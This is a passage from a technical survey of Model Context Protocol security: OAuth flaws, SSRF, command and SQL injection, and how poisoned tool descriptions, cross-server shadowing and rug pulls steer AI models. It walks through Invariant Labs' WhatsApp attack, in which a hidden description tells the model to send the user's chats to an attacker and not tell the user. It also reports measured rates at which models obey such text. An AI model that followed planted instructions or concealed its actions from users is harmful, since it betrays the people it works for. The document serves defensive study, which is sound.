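3. The attacker prepares an authorisation link for that client and gets the accountant to click it.
4. The proxy forwards the accountant's browser to the accounting service, using its usual client ID. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The accounting service sends the browser back to the proxy with a code. The proxy then issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's redirect URI.
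6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the proxy's tools as the accountant. PKCE does not help, because the attacker generated the secret.

The attack depends on the fixed client ID, dynamic registration, remembered consent and the lack of a consent page on the proxy. The missing consent page is the easiest of these for the proxy's operator to fix. MCP's security guidance requires a proxy to ask the user for consent to each new client before it forwards the browser. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the redirect URI. The proxy must also record each approval under the specific client ID, since a general record that the user "has consented" would let the next client skip the consent page.

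Obsidian found the flaw in several companies' live servers, reported it in July and August 2025, and says the vendors fixed it in late September. The server of Square, a payments company, already had a consent page, but Obsidian could bypass it. The attacker approved the page in their own browser, copied the link the proxy sent them to next, and gave it to the victim. The link led straight to Square's authorisation server, which had a record of the victim's earlier consent. One click on it gave the attacker access to the victim's transaction history and bank account details.

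Square's proxy did not check that the process finished in the same browser where someone had approved it. A proxy can check this with a random `state` value. After the user approves, the proxy stores the value in a cookie in that browser and includes it in the link to the service. When the browser returns, the proxy rejects the request unless the two values match. The proxy must not set the cookie before approval, or the attacker could skip the consent page again. The cookie's name should start with `__Host-`, which tells browsers not to accept it from another subdomain. Obsidian showed that an attacker who took over a subdomain of Wix, a website builder, could otherwise plant their own cookie in the victim's browser.

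The same mistake can spread through a shared library. *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (GitLab Advisory Database, 2025) covers the attack in FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers. An advisory in GCVE, another vulnerability database, reports that FastMCP's proxy did not check that the same browser had just given consent. The researchers confirmed the flaw with GitHub logins.

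### Redirect addresses and the state of live servers

An authorisation server must also accept a request only if its redirect URI exactly matches the registered one. Otherwise an attacker can take a legitimate client's ID and substitute their own address. Cato Networks (2025) warned that the defaults of Anthropic's MCP software development kit (SDK) did not check redirect URIs strictly and accepted requests from any website. A malicious page could register a client, complete the OAuth process in a signed-in developer's browser and steal a token.

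Exact matching does not stop the confused deputy attack, in which the attacker's address is properly registered. To prevent this attack, some operators restrict which addresses clients may register. Square tried this after an earlier report, but applied the rule only to new clients, so malicious clients registered before the fix still worked.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 live MCP servers that used OAuth, checking each suspected flaw by hand. They found that 28 servers accepted a redirect URI they should have rejected, including 15 that accepted an entirely different domain. On 81 servers, a client could leave out PKCE or switch to a weaker form of it, and 72 did not show the redirect URI on the consent page. One server had both of the first two flaws, so an attacker who got a user to approve a link could have collected the authorisation code and exchanged it without any secret.

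The researchers found at least one flaw in all 119 servers they tested in the study. They tested only servers that offered dynamic registration, and counted it as a flaw if anyone could register any redirect URI, which was true of 114 of them. Open registration is risky, but an attacker still has to get a user to follow a link, and usually to approve access as well. The 119 servers are also a small and unrepresentative part of the 2,428 OAuth servers that the researchers found.

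### Tokens meant for another service

A token has an *audience*, the service that is supposed to accept it. The invoice server has to reject any token that does not name it as the audience, even a valid one from its own authorisation server. Otherwise, the operator of another service that uses the same authorisation server can take a token the accountant sent to that service and present it to the invoice server.

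*Token passthrough* is a related mistake, in which a server forwards the client's token to the service behind it. That service then can't tell whether a request came from the MCP server or directly from someone holding the token. This makes its logs unreliable and can let requests bypass any limits the MCP server enforces. Obsidian found that on one unnamed server, the MCP token was the victim's token for the underlying service, so a thief could call the service's API directly.

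MCP forbids a server from passing a client's token on to another API. The server must get a separate token for that API. Since the 2025-06-18 revision, clients have also had to name the intended MCP server in the `resource` parameter when they request a token, and servers have had to check that each token they receive was issued for them.

The protection the `resource` parameter provides depends partly on the authorisation server. Suppose a malicious MCP server names the accounting service's real authorisation server as its own. The accountant signs in on a genuine page, and the client sends the resulting token to the malicious server. If the authorisation server honours the `resource` parameter, the token will not work at the accounting service. If it ignores the parameter, as some do, the attacker may be able to use the token there.

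### Requests to internal addresses

During setup, the client fetches several addresses that the MCP server supplied. A malicious server can use them for *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), in which an attacker makes someone else's machine send a request that the attacker could not send directly. (Tool arguments can cause the same problem in the opposite direction, by making the MCP server send the request.)

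The risk is greatest when the client runs in a company's data centre, as it does in a web-based assistant. The client may then be able to reach databases, administration pages and the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that gives a machine its cloud credentials. The attacker may not see the full reply, but can learn from error messages which internal services exist. If the attacker gives the address of one of these services as the "token endpoint", the client's request can change data on it.

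Model Context Protocol recommends that clients require HTTPS for these addresses, block private IP address ranges and apply the same checks to redirects. Checking only the domain name can fail because DNS rebinding can change the IP address after the check. The guidance also suggests that clients in data centres send these requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations. Authorisation servers that accept client metadata documents need similar protection because they fetch an address chosen by an unknown client.

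### Malicious login addresses

Many early hosts could only start local servers. To reach a remote one, users installed mcp-remote, a program that the host starts locally. It receives the host's messages over stdio and passes them to the remote server over HTTP. In July 2025, JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) disclosed that a malicious remote server could exploit mcp-remote to run commands on the user's machine. The flaw is CVE-2025-6514, rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

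The server refuses mcp-remote's request and requires authentication, then supplies a crafted address for the login page in the login metadata. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 passed this address to the operating system to open in a browser. On Windows this went through PowerShell, a command-line program, which ran part of the address as a command. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had only limited control over their arguments. The user didn't have to sign in or approve a tool call. An attacker on the local network could do the same to anyone connecting over plain HTTP by altering the server's reply.

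Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw. MCP's guidance now requires clients to accept only web addresses for the login page, and to allow plain HTTP only for addresses on the same machine during development. It also forbids clients from opening these addresses through a command shell. The first rule is not enough on its own, because JFrog found that a command could also be hidden in an ordinary-looking web address.

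In a web-based client, the equivalent danger is a `javascript:` address, which can run the attacker's script inside the client's page. If that client can also start stdio servers, the script may be able to run programs on the machine. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* lists Gemini CLI, Visual Studio Code and Windsurf among the other clients that had problems with rogue servers. Its findings led to four CVEs.

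### The 2026 flaw in the official Python library

In September 2026, the maintainers of MCP's official Python SDK disclosed that a malicious server could steal the credentials a client used with a genuine login service. Cycode, a security company, had reported the flaw. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), the library did not always check what the MCP server told it about the authorisation server. An attacker could exploit this in two ways:

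- The malicious server could name the attacker's own authorisation server, and the client would send it credentials that belonged to the real one.
- It could supply metadata that named the real authorisation server but gave the attacker's address for the token endpoint. The user would then sign in on the genuine page, and the client would send the results to the attacker.

The client could leak its client secret (a long-lived password for the application), the authorisation code and the PKCE secret. Cycode showed that an attacker could exchange them for a working token with all the permissions the user had granted. Programs that log in without a user present were at greater risk, because nobody had to approve anything.

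The flaw affects clients built with versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it. Servers built with the library are unaffected, as are stdio clients. But for the two login components meant for unattended programs, the advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that names the authorisation server the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides warnings of that type by default. Developers also need to clear stored client registrations once after upgrading. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, they should change its secret and revoke its tokens.

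The 2026-07-28 revision requires three checks that together address this kind of attack:

- **Metadata:** The `issuer` in the metadata must match the address from which the client fetched it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a document on an attacker's site that names an honest issuer, which the client must reject.
- **Stored credentials:** The client must record which issuer each set of credentials belongs to, and must never send them to another. If the MCP server switches to a new authorisation server, the client has to register again. A client ID metadata document is an exception, because the same public address can identify the client everywhere.
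- **Login response:** Before it sends the code anywhere, the client must compare any `iss` value that came with it with the issuer it expected. This check comes from an internet standard, RFC 9207.

The third check stops a *mix-up attack*. In this attack, a client starts a login with the attacker's authorisation server, which forwards the browser to an honest one. The honest server returns a code with its own `iss`, and the client detects the mismatch before it sends the code to the attacker. The comparison would not detect forged metadata that named the honest issuer, because the two values would match, so the client also needs the metadata check.

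The `iss` check also has a gap, because the specification recommends but does not require that authorisation servers include the value. If a server neither sends it nor advertises support for it, the client may proceed. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to make including the value mandatory.

Another 2026 flaw in the Python library let servers obtain credentials more directly. The GitLab Advisory Database's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* reports that the client followed redirects to any site and sent custom headers there, including any API keys they contained.

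### How the rules changed

MCP had no authentication rules for remote servers at first, and has added to them in every revision since:

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No authentication required for remote servers |
| 2025-03-26 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE for HTTP connections; dynamic registration recommended |
| 2025-06-18 | Servers must publish metadata that names their authorisation server; `resource` parameter and audience checks required |
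| 2025-11-25 | Client metadata documents preferred; dynamic registration becomes a fallback; explicit guidance on consent in proxies |
| 2026-07-28 | Clients must check `iss` if present; credentials tied to their issuer; dynamic registration deprecated |

A server written to an early revision can keep working while missing most of these protections. Dhamsania (2026) raises the same risk in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers implemented only as much of OAuth as clients needed to connect. Even the official Python library did not get its issuer checks until almost six weeks after the July 2026 revision.

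Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* welcomes the July changes but argues that they cover only how a client authenticates to a server. The specification still leaves each organisation to identify individual agents, control what they may do on someone's behalf and keep an audit trail. An optional extension addresses part of this for companies. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced that it was stable in June 2026. The extension lets a company's own login system decide which MCP servers its employees may use, so employees sign in once without approving each server separately. Attackers then have fewer consent pages to exploit, but an administrator's mistake can affect everyone.

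### How many servers use OAuth

The most widely quoted figure comes from Astrix, a security company. Its *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 8.5% of open-source MCP servers used OAuth, while 53% relied on API keys or personal access tokens, which often stay valid for a long time. Astrix collected the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to classify them. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, and the model could not identify the type of credential in 26.4% of cases.

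The survey mostly covers how servers log in to the services behind them, such as GitHub or a database, rather than how clients log in to servers. Many of the servers run locally and need no client login. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 30.45% is therefore a better measure of OAuth use among live remote servers. Padilla's much lower figure, about 8%, comes from a smaller and skewed sample. Padilla also notes that some of the fixed tokens were predictable or empty, so a server that nominally requires a token may be open to anyone.

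*MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported in December 2026 that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication. That is higher than the 40.55% in Zhou and colleagues' earlier count, but the two counts used different lists of servers, so they do not show that the share has grown.

None of these surveys measures how many servers follow the July 2026 rules. Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* has started to check 39 public servers against 23 requirements. By 3 November 2026, it had results for 611 of the 897 server-requirement pairs.

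## Discovering tools and trusting their descriptions

After a client connects to a server and obtains any token it needs, it requests the list of tools. The server's operator controls that list, and the host passes most of it to the model. A malicious operator can therefore attack the user before the model calls any tools.

### From the server to the model's context

The client sends `tools/list` and receives the tool definitions. Besides the name, description and input schema, a definition may include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The combined definitions from all the host's servers stay in the model's context for every turn of the conversation. If the accountant's assistant uses an invoice server and an e-mail server, the model might read something like this:

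```text
export_invoices: Export one month of invoices as a spreadsheet.
    month (text)
send_email: Send an e-mail from the user's account.
    to (text), subject (text), body (text)
```

The accountant may see only part of this text. Hosts typically show the tool names, and sometimes the descriptions, only once, when the user approves a server. Nothing in MCP requires the displayed text to match what the model receives, as Rashidi (2026) points out in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*.

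MCP does not limit the length or content of a tool's description, and most software does not check them. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined the code of eleven frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build AI agents, and found that all eleven passed descriptions to the model unchecked. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven finished hosts, including Claude Desktop and Cline, and found that five did not check definitions for suspicious content.

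Models follow instructions in tool descriptions because honest descriptions contain them too. A file server's description might include an instruction to use a newer tool instead of an older one, and the model should comply. MCP has no marker that distinguishes such an instruction from one to misuse a tool. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2025 that language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens".

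### Tool poisoning

In tool poisoning, the attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool definition. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that an effective poisoned description has three parts: a condition that triggers the action, the harmful action itself and a plausible reason for it. In one example, the description of a tool named `security_check` tells the model to read the user's SSH key before any file operation, supposedly to verify permissions. When the user asks for a new file, the model first reads the key with a legitimate file tool.

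The model never calls `security_check`, so restricting what that tool can do would not help. Running the malicious server in a sandbox would not help either, because the legitimate file server reads the key. The attacker still needs the model to send the key somewhere, for example with an e-mail tool.

Attackers can also put instructions in other text that a server supplies. Rashidi tried eight techniques for placing text in descriptions, input schemas, tool names, error messages and definitions that changed after approval, and all eight delivered the text to the model's context. Rashidi repeated the tests with three independently developed Python server libraries and got the same results.

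One of the techniques used Unicode tag characters, which are invisible in most programs. A user could read the whole description in the approval dialog and see nothing wrong. However, Rashidi tested only whether the hidden text arrived, not whether a model would follow it. Shaikh and Montaruli tried other invisible characters on 18 models, and the attack failed in all 209 valid tests.

### Altering the use of another server's tool

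A poisoned description can also change how the model uses a different server's tools, because the model reads all the definitions together. Researchers call this cross-server shadowing. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates it in Cursor, the code editor. The security company connected Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server that offered a "fact of the day" tool. The attack ran as follows:

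1. The user approves the fact tool, which has a harmless one-line description.
2. The next time the malicious server starts, it returns a new description for the same tool. Cursor does not tell the user about the change.
3. The new description contains instructions for using WhatsApp's `send_message` tool. It directs the model to replace the recipient with the attacker's number, supposedly a proxy that forwards messages, and to include the user's recent chats. It also tells the model not to mention this to the user.
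4. The user asks the assistant to send a message. The model calls the genuine `send_message` tool with the attacker's number and adds the chats it retrieved earlier.
5. Cursor asks the user to confirm the call. The message appears to be a short greeting because the stolen text is out of view to the right, and the recipient appears only as a phone number.
6. The user approves, and WhatsApp delivers the chats to the attacker.

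The model never called the fact tool, and the WhatsApp server did what the model requested. WhatsApp's encryption did not help because the attacker was the message's recipient. The confirmation dialog was the last chance to stop the attack. Huang and colleagues reported in 2026 that Claude Desktop and Cline also required users to scroll sideways to see long values in full.

Invariant Labs also got the model to leak WhatsApp contacts without a malicious server, by injecting instructions through an incoming message. This was slightly harder, and the company suggests that models may be trained to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

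### Name collisions

Tool names only have to be unique within one server. If a malicious server also offers a tool called `export_invoices`, a host that keeps one definition per name may keep the attacker's. The accountant's request then goes to the attacker's server, which receives the arguments and can return false invoices.

The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts distinguish between tools that share a name, for example by adding a server identifier to each tool's name. It warns against using the `serverInfo` name as that identifier because two servers can supply the same name. Agno's *Namespaced MCP tools prevent collisions in multi-server environments* (2025) describes an optional prefix of this kind in the Agno framework.

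Another framework, Pydantic AI, refuses to register a second tool under a name already in use. This blocked 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 attack scenarios before the model read anything. As a result, attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 22.9% across the whole study. Five other frameworks couldn't load both tools, so the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious definition. The results for those five therefore assume that the malicious tool always replaces the legitimate one when their names collide.

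Refusing duplicates can also prevent an honest tool from loading, whereas prefixes let both tools work. But neither method prevents shadowing, because a description can refer to another tool by its full name. The description in the WhatsApp attack named both the server and the tool.

### Rug pulls

The WhatsApp attack also included a rug pull, in which a tool changes after the user has approved it. MCP allows tools to change for legitimate reasons. Under both revisions, a server can announce a change with `notifications/tools/list_changed`, and the client then requests the list again. Neither revision requires the host to ask the user for approval again. Rashidi notes that the notification signals that the client's copy is out of date but does not request the user's approval of the new version.

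An attacker doesn't have to send the notification. In the WhatsApp attack, the new description arrived when the server next started and the client fetched the list anyway. Invariant Labs adds that a server could make the change only briefly or only for certain users, making the attack hard for others to trace.

Shaikh and Montaruli reported the lack of protection against rug pulls to the maintainers of the MCP SDK. The maintainers rejected the report, replying that protection comes from "host-side review of tool calls" and not from a notification that the attacker controls. They are right about the notification, but the chance to review the call did not protect the WhatsApp user, because the dialog hid the stolen text. A host can detect the change earlier, without relying on an honest server, by comparing each new tool list with the one the user approved.

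### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

*MCPTox* was the first large test of tool poisoning. Wang and colleagues took 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers, used language models to help write 1,348 test cases, and checked each one by hand. Each case paired an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned definition in the model's system prompt alongside the server's real tools, sent the request and recorded which calls the model tried to make. They counted an attack as successful if the model tried to carry out the harmful action with one of the real tools.

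They tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. Those that changed an argument in a call the user wanted, as in the WhatsApp case, worked best, at 46.7%. Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest refusal rate, did so less than 3% of the time. Most of the failed attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned text.

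More capable models were often more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' greater skill at following instructions. Reasoning also increased vulnerability. For example, attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded 58.5% of the time with reasoning and 23.7% without it.

In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested newer models and let their tool calls run. Each model had access to a folder with a planted secret, a legitimate server with file and web tools, and a malicious server with a poisoned definition. The researchers combined 18 models and 45 attack scenarios with the eleven frameworks and a plain API. Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 valid tests, or 22.9%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model made the call the attacker wanted, even if no data left the machine. In 255 tests, the secret reached the server they used as a stand-in for an attacker's.

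| Developer | *MCPTox* (2025) | Shaikh and Montaruli (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.3% | Claude Fable 5 0.4%; Opus 4.8 1.5%; Sonnet 5 1.9%; Haiku 4.5 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5 14.5% |
| OpenAI | o1-mini 72.8%; GPT-4o-mini 61.8%; GPT-3.5 Turbo 14.9% | GPT-5.5 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B 38.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 59.7%; Gemma 2 9B 14.5% | Gemma 3 27B 4.1% |
| DeepSeek | R1 70.9%; V3 56.5% | R1 3.6%; V3.2 44.0% |
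| Alibaba | Qwen3, with reasoning: 8B 41.8%; 14B 27.1%; 32B 58.5%; 235B 50.6%. Without: 14.0%; 5.1%; 23.7%; 17.2% | Qwen3-Next-80B 29.8% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B 24.6%; 8B 14.1% | Llama 4 Scout 28.1%; Maverick 44.1% |
| Mistral | "Mistral" (version not given) 8.3% | Mistral Large 2 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B 34.3%; Mistral Large 3 43.7% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 70.2% | |
| Zhipu | | GLM-5 24.3% |
| Amazon | | Nova Pro 49.7% |

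Differences between the two columns are not evidence of a trend, because the studies used different attacks and counted success differently. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both, with an attack success rate of 70.9% in one and 3.6% in the other. Within the 2026 study, the newest Anthropic models did far better than the two older ones. Mistral's models showed the opposite pattern, and the newer and larger Mistral Large 3 was the most vulnerable.

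Shaikh and Montaruli concluded that models, not frameworks, provided all the deliberate resistance. Nine of the twelve configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Apart from Pydantic AI, the exceptions were smolagents and AG2. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had a rate of 34.4%. AG2, which rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required, had a rate of 4.6%.

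Even resistant models were sometimes inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 5 failed ten tests, and in four of them it identified the prompt injection in writing but still made the call the attacker wanted. Across all models, attacks written in Chinese or German and presented as compliance requirements succeeded 66% of the time.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) also found large differences between models. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebMCP, a related technology that lets web pages offer tools to AI agents. Attacks that relied on a tool's wording succeeded between 0% and 78% of the time, depending on the model and the attack. Attacks that relied only on the tool's presence succeeded at least 82% of the time.

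Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, since the same model gave different results in different hosts. This contradicts Shaikh and Montaruli less than it seems to. Huang and colleagues tested finished products, some with their own checks and approval dialogs, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all but one. They could therefore show that hosts differ, but not whether changing the host has a larger effect than changing the model.

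By mid-2026, the best models resisted nearly all known poisoning attacks, while almost half succeeded against other models. The low rates may overstate the safety of the best models because Shaikh and Montaruli based their attacks on published techniques, which may have appeared in the models' training data, and did not adapt the wording to each model as a determined attacker would.

### What servers declare about themselves

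The annotations in a tool definition are short claims that software can read. For example, `readOnlyHint` indicates whether a tool leaves its environment unchanged, and `destructiveHint` whether its changes may be destructive. A host might use these to decide when to ask for confirmation. If an annotation is missing, the host should assume that the tool can make destructive changes and contact outside systems.

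The server supplies the annotations, so a malicious server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Clients therefore must not rely on annotations from servers they don't trust. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that most clients treat every installed server as trusted. It recommends network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

The client and server also declare their capabilities. The client now repeats its capabilities in every request, so the server can check each request separately. The 2026-07-28 Model Context Protocol specification defines an error for the server to return if a request doesn't declare a capability the server needs.

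A strict client would also check incoming messages, for example by rejecting a server's request for user input if the client had not declared support for elicitation. It is unclear how consistently clients check every message, because published tests of MCP clients have concentrated on poisoned descriptions. Even strict enforcement would have limited value here, because the `tools` capability shows only that a server offers tools, not what they do. Like an annotation, it is the server's own claim unless a third party certifies it.

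### Shared and cached tool lists

Under the 2025-11-25 revision, a server could give each connection a different list of tools. The 2026-07-28 revision forbids this. The list can still change over time and vary with the user's permissions, so an administrator may see more tools than an ordinary employee. Servers should also return the tools in a consistent order.

This rule makes some attacks easier to detect. Two clients with the same permissions should receive the same list, so a company could compare the lists its employees receive. But a malicious server can ignore the rule, and it can still recognise an individual user by their token.

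The July 2026 revision also requires servers to include two caching fields with each list:

```json
{"id": 2, "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "tools": [{"name": "export_invoices",
              "description": "Export one month of invoices as a spreadsheet",
              "inputSchema": {"type": "object",
                              "required": ["month"],
                              "properties": {"month": {"type": "string"}}}}],
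   "ttlMs": 300000,
   "cacheScope": "private"}}
```

`ttlMs` is how long the client may treat the list as fresh, in milliseconds, which is five minutes here. `cacheScope` controls who may reuse the list. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) allows a shared gateway to give a `public` list to any user, even if the original request required a login. The gateway may reuse a `private` list only for the same authorisation context, so a different access token needs a separate cache. A change notification makes the stored copy stale immediately. If fetching a new list fails, the client may keep using the old one.

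McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, the proposal that introduced these fields, considers the possibility that a malicious server sets an excessively long `ttlMs`. It rates the risk as minimal because clients can ignore the value. Other problems could follow from mistakes in caching. The cases below are an analysis of the rules, not reports of actual attacks:

| Mistake | Possible result | What limits the harm |
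|---|---|---|
| A server marks an administrator's list as `public` | A gateway shows the administrator's tools to ordinary users, who learn their names and arguments | The server still has to check permissions on every call |
| A server marks a list as `public` although it contains text written by one customer | That customer can poison the context of other customers' models without running a server | The server can keep customers' text out of shared lists |
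| A gateway stores a poisoned `public` list for a long time | Users keep receiving it after the operator has repaired the server | The gateway can set its own time limit and clear its cache |
| A client keeps an old list because it cannot fetch a new one | The model keeps using a definition that the operator has withdrawn | The client can refuse lists beyond a certain age |

According to a comment in McCaffrey's proposal, a missing `cacheScope` means `public`, although the same document makes the field mandatory on the grounds that no default is safe for older servers. A cautious client would treat a missing value as `private`. On the server side, the official Python library defaults safely to `private` and a `ttlMs` of 0, which developers can change, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

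### Scanning and signing definitions

Software makers disagree about who should check tool definitions. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library should pass on the information unchanged. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that the documentation for its agent framework, AutoGen, describes MCP servers as trusted. Trusting the server is reasonable when it is a company's own, but less so when a user has just found it in a public directory.

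A host can scan descriptions for suspicious text before the model sees them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine legitimately mentioned another tool. The scanner missed attacks in other languages, attacks worded as policies and attacks outside the description. Scanning can therefore stop crude attacks, but a clean result does not mean a tool is safe.

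Rashidi recommends that the approval dialog show exactly what the model will receive. To do this, a host could display invisible characters as visible codes, or reject any definition that contains them. It would also have to show the descriptions inside the input schema, which the model reads too.

A publisher can digitally sign a tool definition with a private key, and the host can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. In 2025, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed ETDI, which combines signed definitions with OAuth and access policies. They designed it to stop rug pulls and tool squatting, in which an attacker's tool poses as a trusted one. But a signature does not show that a definition is harmless. A malicious publisher can sign a poisoned description, or sign a new version after the user has approved the first, so the host still needs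 to ask for approval when a definition changes.

### Pinning approved definitions

A host can detect changes by itself if it stores a hash of each definition the user approves. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a short value, and even a small change to the text produces a different value. Storing this value for later comparison is called pinning. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend pinning, but none of the frameworks they examined compared a new tool list with the previous one.

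For the accountant's invoice server, pinning could work like this:

1. The host takes the whole definition of `export_invoices`, including its title, schemas and annotations.
2. It writes the definition in a standard form, with the fields sorted and the spacing uniform, so that a harmless change of order does not alter the hash.
3. It calculates the hash and, once the accountant approves the tool, stores it with the server's address. A local server has no address, so the host stores the command that starts it.
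4. Whenever it receives a new list, it calculates the hash again before it shows the definition to the model.
5. If the hash differs, or if the tool is new, the host withholds the tool and asks the accountant to approve it. For a changed tool, it shows the old and new text side by side.

Over four days, the results might look like this (the hashes are shortened and invented):

| Day | Definition received | Hash | What the tool does | Host's response |
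|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | "Export one month of invoices as a spreadsheet" | `5d0c…` | Exports the invoices | Asks for approval and stores the hash |
| Tuesday | Unchanged | `5d0c…` | Exports the invoices | Allows the tool |
| Wednesday | The same sentence, followed by an instruction about `send_email` | `e81f…` | The model never receives the definition | Withholds the tool and asks again |
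| Thursday | Monday's text again | `5d0c…` | Exports the invoices and sends a copy to the attacker | Allows the tool |

Pinning a hash of the tool's definition would have exposed the changed description in the WhatsApp attack. But if the operator changes the server's code and leaves the definition alone, the hash still matches and the host doesn't detect the change. For a local server, the host can also pin the exact version of the package, which prevents an unnoticed update. It can't do this for a remote server, whose code runs on someone else's machine.

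Pinning also fails if the first definition is already malicious and the user approves it. Honest servers update their tools too, so users may get frequent approval requests and start accepting them without reading. A host can reduce these requests by ignoring changes to icons and other details that the model never receives, but it should not ignore small wording changes, since one added sentence was enough on Wednesday.

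## Calling tools and reading their results

Each tool call moves data in two directions. The model sends arguments, which the server uses in a command, a database query or a web request, and the server returns a result, which enters the model's context. An attacker can exploit either direction without running a malicious server. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), which analyses the code of MCP servers, argues that developers have to secure both.

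### How an argument becomes an attack

The model writes a tool call's arguments after reading everything in its context, so a supplier who plants text in an invoice may be able to influence them. A server's developer may miss this risk by assuming that arguments come from a well-meaning user. If the server doesn't require authentication, an attacker can skip the model and send the call directly.

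Inserting an argument into text that another program interprets is dangerous. Suppose the invoice server's export tool builds a command for the operating system's shell, including a file name that the model chose. The shell treats some characters as separators between commands, so a crafted file name can add a second command that runs with the server's permissions, an attack called *command injection*. The server can prevent this by starting the export program directly, without a shell, and passing the file name as a separate value.

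*SQL injection* does the same to a database query. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and reported vulnerabilities in three. One was the server for Apache Doris, an analytics database. It checked the user's token, assigned a clearance level and validated each query, but it did not check `db_name`, the query function's parameter for the database name. The server put this value in front of the query, so an attacker could insert whole SQL statements through it. Validation did not catch them because it covered only the first part of the text. Apache issued a patch in December 2025, about a month after Akamai's report.

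The server for Apache Pinot, another database, accepted any query that began with the word SELECT, and over HTTP it did not require a login. StarTree, which makes the server, added optional OAuth, but Akamai says the injection flaw is still in the code. The third server reveals a database's structure to anyone who can reach the server, and Alibaba declined to fix this.

A server can prevent most SQL injection by sending values to the database separately from the query. Database and table names generally can't be sent this way, so the server should check them against a fixed list. It can also log in to the database with an account that can only read certain tables.

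### The SSRF flaw at Google, JPMorgan and others

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) can affect servers as well as clients. A tool argument can make a non-malicious server send a request on an attacker's behalf, for example if the argument is a web address that leads to an internal database or a cloud provider's metadata service.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported on 6 October that five organisations had fixed this flaw in their servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five cases.

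Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which can also send requests to web services. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), published on 30 July, explains that the toolbox did some checking of arguments but did not control where a request ended up. An attack could run as follows:

1. An operator sets up a tool that contacts one particular service and lets the model fill in part of the path.
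2. The attacker gets the model to supply a crafted path.
3. The path causes the service to redirect the request to another address, or changes the destination directly.
4. The toolbox follows without checking the new IP address, and contacts an internal system.

The flaw affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked IP addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding.

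JPMorgan's server searched documentation and had two tools that fetched pages. One checked each domain against a list of allowed domains, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so its changes introduced the flaw.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that unrelated teams would produce it. The five cases support that prediction, but they don't show how common the flaw is, because that would require also counting the servers without it. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal servers still had unresolved findings in October, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

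*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), by the same researcher, recommends checking the IP address at the moment of connection to defend against DNS rebinding. The server should not follow redirects by default, and must check each new destination if it does. The operating system or container should also restrict the server's outgoing traffic, in case the server's own checks fail. A tool that has to open any public web page cannot be limited to a short list of allowed destinations, but it can still block private addresses.

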